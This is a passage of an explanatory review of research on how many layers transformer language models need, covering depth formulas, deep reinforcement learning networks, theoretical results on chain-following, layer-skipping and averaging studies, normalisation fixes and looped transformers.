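Fahim and Karim use this formula to suggest that GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3 may have about four to five times too many layers. This is hard to believe because the formula failed on their own models. The table compares the layer counts of released models, as given by Fahim and Karim and by Dey and colleagues, with the depths that Levine and colleagues' formula would recommend.

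| Model | Year | Parameters | Layers | Recommended by the 2020 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 96 | 80 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 118 | about 90 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 32 | about 55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 80 | about 73 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 126 | about 87 |

Layer counts have grown more slowly than parameter counts. If developers keep the ratio of width to layers constant, a model with eight times as many parameters has only twice as many layers. The 2020 formula would make small models deeper and the largest ones shallower, whereas Fahim and Karim would make all of these models shallower.

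### Networks with a thousand layers

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, networks usually have only two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) found that many more layers can help. Its agents control a simulated robot arm, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid, and must reach a given goal without seeing demonstrations or receiving rewards for progress.

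The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a network called the critic to estimate which future states an action is likely to lead to. The critic learns by distinguishing states that came later in the same attempt from states in other attempts. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near the goal.

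| Task | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Ant in a big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 times |
| Humanoid without a maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2 to 50 times. The largest ratios partly reflect how badly the shallow networks performed. On another humanoid maze, for example, the score rose about a thousandfold, but only from 0.06 to 59.

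The deeper networks in the table also have more parameters, but size does not explain their advantage. On all three tasks used to compare depth with width, a network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 2,048. Wang and colleagues count about 35 million parameters in the wide network, but only about 2 million in even a 32-layer network of width 256.

Performance often jumped at a certain depth instead of improving gradually. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers, but walked upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer agent struggled at the wall, while one with 256 layers learned to vault over it. Scores in this maze continued to improve up to 1,024 layers, although only the critic was that deep. The actor had 512 layers because training became unstable with more.

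A deeper network might do better only because it explores more and so collects better data. To separate this effect from any advantage in learning, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped both in collecting useful data and in learning from it.

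These results show that four layers were too few for these tasks, but they are weak evidence about whether a language model with 80 layers needs more. They also depend on the training method. Using more than four layers did not improve standard methods that learn to predict future rewards. When the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded experience, going from 4 layers to 64 sharply reduced performance on two of three tasks and slightly improved it on the third.

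## Whether language models build on their earlier layers

The main argument for depth is that later layers can reuse the results of earlier ones. In a language model, this should help most with questions that take several steps, such as who manages the manager of Ana's manager. Theorists have worked out how many layers such questions need, and other researchers have looked inside trained models to see whether later layers do reuse earlier results.

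### Following a chain of links

Suppose a text states that A reports to B, B to C, and so on up to I, and the question is who is eight steps above A. Following the links one by one takes eight steps. A transformer can do it in fewer, because attention can look up information for every position in the text at the same time. Once each position has its own link, the next layer follows that link to another position and copies back the link stored there. Every link then spans two steps, and each further layer doubles the span.

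| Steps spanned | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
| 2 | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | – |
| 4 | E | F | G | H | I | – | – | – |
| 8 | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that this works for a task in which each link leads from a symbol to whatever followed its last earlier occurrence. In the string baebcabebdea, the final a last appeared just before a b, and that b last appeared just before a c, so following two links gives c. Following k links takes log₂ k layers, rounded down, plus two. Eight links take five layers, two to find the first link and three that each double the number of links followed. The width need not grow with k.

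For long chains, they also showed that the number of layers must grow in proportion to log k unless the width times the number of attention heads is nearly as large as k. This result depends on an unproved conjecture that many computers, each with little memory, cannot quickly tell one large ring of connections from two rings of half the size. Small trained transformers matched the theory closely. On strings of 100 symbols, models with four layers learned chains of up to 4 links, models with five layers up to 8, and models with six up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the doubling method.

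Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied two broader tasks: deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, and tracking a state that changes with every symbol. For n points or n symbols, a number of layers proportional to log n is enough. If the number of layers is fixed, the width has to grow faster than any power of n, again under standard conjectures. Their shallowest method for tracking a state takes 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up, so 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and 80 layers about 262,000. With 32 layers, their method for paths can handle 128 points, but only if the input also contains about two million blank tokens as working space.

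To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to follow the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. Their fitted trend implies that, at width 512, a 6-layer model can follow about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer model about 313. Widening the 6-layer model from 128 to 1,024 raised the number only from about 9 to 30. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need a width of roughly 2^49 to follow 313 shuffles. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the four widths tested, but even within the tested range, adding layers helped far more than widening the model.

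### Loops and written steps

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so it can perform as many steps in sequence as a deep model with only the parameters of a shallow one. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs use such loops, which let one set of weights handle inputs of any length.

Another way is to write out intermediate steps before answering, known as chain of thought. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input and passes through all the layers, so a result from the last layer can return to the first. However, writing out steps loses some of the efficiency gained from doubling. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer needs at least k written tokens to follow k links, unless it is very wide. The required width is of order N/k⁶ for a text of N tokens, so with eight links the theorem restricts only extremely long texts. They did not determine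 what models with more layers can do when they also write out steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed, under the same conjectures as before, that log n written steps are not enough for their two tasks.

Writing also discards information. In *Computational depth is all you need*, an essay from the research company Q Labs, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) estimate that the last layer's vector holds about 100,000 bits, while a written token carries about 17. They still recommend increasing both depth and written reasoning for now, because people can read and check written steps.

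### What removing a layer changes

The theorems show what layers can do, but trained models may use them differently. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts examined released models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K collection, skipped one layer at a time by passing its input on unchanged, and measured how much the contributions of the later layers changed.

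Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them but still changed the prediction of the next token. Another version of the test skipped a layer only for the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half therefore seems to adjust the probabilities for the current prediction and to produce few results that the model uses later.

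The logit lens, a method that turns the vector after any layer into a prediction, supports this reading. These early predictions start to approach the final one around the middle of the network. Each layer's contribution also drops sharply there, relative to the vector it adds to.

If a model solved a problem one step per layer, it should use its later layers more for longer problems. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average layer position, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, for maths problems of different difficulty and questions that combine different numbers of facts. The average did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. In a worked arithmetic problem, all the numbers, including those needed only for the last step, stayed about equally important until the middle of the network.

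They also tested whether a deeper model does anything new. For every pairing of a layer in Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a layer in the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, they trained a linear formula to predict the larger model's vectors from the smaller model's. Predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. If the larger model had added new stages after those of the smaller one, its last layers should have been hard to predict. The larger model instead seems to spread a similar computation over more layers.

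The tests of difficulty used only 20 examples per level, and the layer matching used only one pair of models. An average over all layers could also miss a few that perform a decisive extra step. The results for Qwen 3, a newer series, were similar but weaker, except in the 32-billion-parameter version. That model's early layers worked largely independently, and from about layer 40 it began to combine their results across the text.

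Transformers can also learn to use later layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and these models did so, especially when they had to predict only the answers rather than the questions too. Training an existing Llama model further on the same arithmetic hardly changed how it used its layers. Pretraining on ordinary text, much of which no amount of calculation can predict, may therefore partly explain the difference.

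Deeper models still perform better. Across 132 open models, depth predicted benchmark scores even after Csordás and colleagues accounted for width and feed-forward layer size. Their regression did not include the amount of training text, which also affects scores. Even if greater depth does improve scores, the extra layers could do so without adding new steps of reasoning, for example by making the same estimate more precise.

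### Averaging over similar layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers do exactly this. They compared three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What the layers do | Expected changes from layer to layer |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Build new features from earlier ones | Simple inputs stop changing early, and deeper models add new stages |
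| Smooth refinement | Follow one gradual path in small steps | Small changes, with neighbouring layers pushing in similar directions |
| Averaging | Make similar corrections with different errors | Small changes, mostly in unrelated directions |

Researchers measured how far each layer rotates the vector that passes through the network. In Pythia-410m, an open model with 24 layers, the first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90 degrees and most layers in between by roughly 26. This was true for 99.6% of tokens. The vectors that stopped changing early belonged mostly to the first token of a document, where there is no earlier text to use. In deeper models, the middle layers rotated the vector less, by an angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Neighbouring layers changed the vector in largely unrelated directions, which is more consistent with averaging across layers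 than with smooth refinement from one layer to the next.

Averaging also predicts how the loss should depend on depth. If ℓ layers make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss should shrink as 1/ℓ. To check, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

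to 203 results from the Chinchilla models, where m is the width, ℓ the number of layers and D the amount of training text. L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training text become. They found β = 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with 1.

With β = 1.2, doubling the layers reduces the depth-limited part of the loss to about 44% of its previous size, or to between 35% and 54% given the uncertainty in β. If that part were 0.10 nats, the first doubling would lower the loss by about 0.056 nats and the second by about 0.025. The other parts of the loss stay the same only if the width is unchanged. If the number of parameters is fixed, doubling the layers means shrinking the width by about 30%, which raises the width-limited part by about 40%.

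The exponent alone is not enough to identify the mechanism. In experiments with small residual networks, Liu and colleagues trained students of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When every layer of the teacher had different random weights, the exponent was close to 1, as expected from averaging. When all the layers had the same weights, so that the vectors changed smoothly, the exponent rose to about 3 after enough training, but before that it could also be close to 1. Liu and colleagues therefore also rely on the directions of the changes.

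The deeper Chinchilla models are usually also wider, so the effects of depth and width are hard to separate in the fit. Liu and colleagues proposed the formula based on earlier results and could not derive it from first principles. It still fits well, with an average error of 0.4%.

### Calculations that span several layers

Researchers who trace individual calculations inside models often find layers that depend on one another. Csordás and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues that described many such mechanisms, including one for addition. In their own tests, Csordás and colleagues also found pairs of layers in which one directly used the other's output. But they argue that known mechanisms combine simple operations into one larger operation, and they know of no case in which a model flexibly combines several large operations to solve a harder problem. A later study by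 Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026), which Vegesna and Dahal cite, may be closer to such a case. It describes an internal workspace in which a transformer links reasoning steps across layers without writing them down.

Liu and colleagues accept that some composition takes place. They repeated an earlier experiment on Pythia-12b with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the vectors for the landmark's name, then restored single vectors to see which ones brought the answer back. Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that seems to collect information about the Space Needle and a later one that seems to pick out the city. So layers may average within a group while one group builds on another. If so, making a model deeper mostly adds layers to existing groups.

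How much the later layers matter depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues report that when Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, its performance on a broad test of knowledge changed little, but its maths got worse. The maths results suggest that the later layers are useful, but don't show whether they compute in successive steps.

### The curse of depth

Another reply is that the cause lies in how transformers normalise their vectors. Most current models rescale the input of each layer to a standard size, then add the layer's output to a running total carried by the residual connections. As the total grows, each new output becomes a smaller share of it. For example, if every layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the total has a length of about 2 after four layers and 10 after a hundred. The next layer's vector is then about half as long as the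 total in the first case and a tenth as long in the second. Larger weights in the later layers could compensate, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages them.

As a result, later layers come closer to doing nothing, which Wenfang Sun and colleagues called the "curse of depth" in 2025. They proposed scaling down the normalised values inside each layer, which slows the growth of the total. On this view, the second half of Llama is weak because of its particular design, and a better design could make more use of the same layers.

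Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested this idea at several sizes. They divided the transformer into opening, middle and closing layers. Before each group of middle layers and before the closing ones, they replaced the running total h with

Norm(h) + αe,

where Norm rescales h to a standard size, e is the output of the opening layers and α sets how much of it to add. Later contributions then no longer have to compete with an ever larger total.

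Chen and colleagues also made models deeper during training. They started each model with two groups of middle layers, trained it for between half and four fifths of the run, and then copied the groups so that it finished with four. They reasoned that networks learn simple patterns first, and that extra layers at that stage may waste computation.

The table shows how much more computation a standard transformer needs to match each variant's loss, at a budget of 10^20 operations. Chen and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each design.

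| Design | Computation a standard transformer needs |
|---|---|
| More layers, no other change | 1.08 times |
| Rescaling step, usual number of layers | 1.25 times |
| Rescaling step and more layers | 1.34 times |
| Rescaling step, layers added during training | 1.55 times |

Adding layers alone helped little. The rescaling step helped even at the usual depth, and its advantage grew with the budget. This supports the view that normalisation limits how much standard models gain from their layers.

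Vegesna and Dahal measured the full design's advantage as 1.6 times at 10^20 operations and projected that it would reach 3.1 times at 10^26. The projection depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents, 0.1112 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the new design, which makes the advantage grow by about 12% with every tenfold increase in computation. If the difference were half as large, the projected advantage at 10^26 would be about 2.2 times.

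Chen and colleagues checked the trend with one larger model, which has 7.4 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^21 operations to train. Its loss was slightly better than predicted. They estimated its advantage over a standard transformer at 1.8 times, but had to extrapolate because they had no standard model of that size. The model also matched an estimated score for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the computation. Most of that reduction must have other causes, such as better training text.

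The new design keeps more layers active. Chen and colleagues used the logit lens to record the layer at which a model's prediction comes close to its final one. At 10^20 operations, this was layer 20 in the standard design with more layers, layer 24 with the rescaling step and layer 36 when layers were added during training. But a prediction that settles later does not prove that the later layers build on earlier results, because they could instead be averaging over more estimates.

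### Running the same layers again

Researchers can use looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, to test whether extra steps help without extra parameters. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues that compared models with the same amount of training text and computation. A model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on maths problems, against 29.3 for one with 24 different layers, but its perplexity on ordinary text was worse, at 7.90 against 7.40. This suggests that reasoning depends more on the number of steps, while predicting text in general also needs parameters to store knowledge. However, the maths scores did not follow a clear trend as fewer layers were run more times. Compared with the 24-layer model, the score was 0.9 points lower with 8 layers run three times, 0.5 higher with 6 layers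 run four times, and 4.5 lower with 4 layers run six times.

For general text, repeating layers can help much less than adding new ones. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimate that running a group of layers r times helps as much as having r^0.46 different groups, so four runs count as about 1.9 groups. In their example, a model with 410 million parameters that loops four times performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

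Chen and colleagues found a smaller penalty when every token of training text was new, with repeated layers needing only 6 to 16% more computation than separate ones to reach the same loss. At 10^20 operations, a standard transformer needed 1.36 times as much computation as a model that used the rescaling step and increased its loops during training. But the best fixed number of loops stayed between one and two at every budget. When they instead trained on the same 100 million tokens ten times, the best number rose with the budget, from about one to about seven. Adding loops matched the best loss they got from enlarging the model, with less than half the computation. They argue that overfitting depends on the parameters a model stores rather than the layers it runs, so looping adds depth without adding capacity to memorise.

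A looped model can also run more loops after training. Le and colleagues report that Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, scored 58.5% with 8 loops on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Its accuracy rose to 64.7% with 16 loops but only to 65.2% with 32, and each doubling nearly halved its speed. Extra loops may keep helping for longer on tasks with explicit chains. In an experiment by Kohli and colleagues that the survey describes, a looped model trained on chains of up to 12 links solved some longer ones when it ran more loops.

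Developers have begun to train looped models at large scale. Ouro, for example, was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, according to *Truncate or Not?* (2026).

Other recurrent transformers feed the final vector for each token into the computation of the next one, so the results of late layers can reach later tokens without first becoming text. In the models that Csordás and colleagues studied, late layers had almost no such influence. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares two ways of giving a recurrent model of this kind more computation: doubling the number of layers, or inserting an unwritten "thought" token after every ordinary token and running it through the existing layers. Adding thought tokens gave 67% of the improvement from doubling the layers in a 16-layer model, and 81% in a 20-layer model. The models with thought tokens had about 48% fewer parameters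 than the deeper ones. Most of the benefit of the extra layers therefore came from additional computation, which the model could also get by reusing its existing layers.
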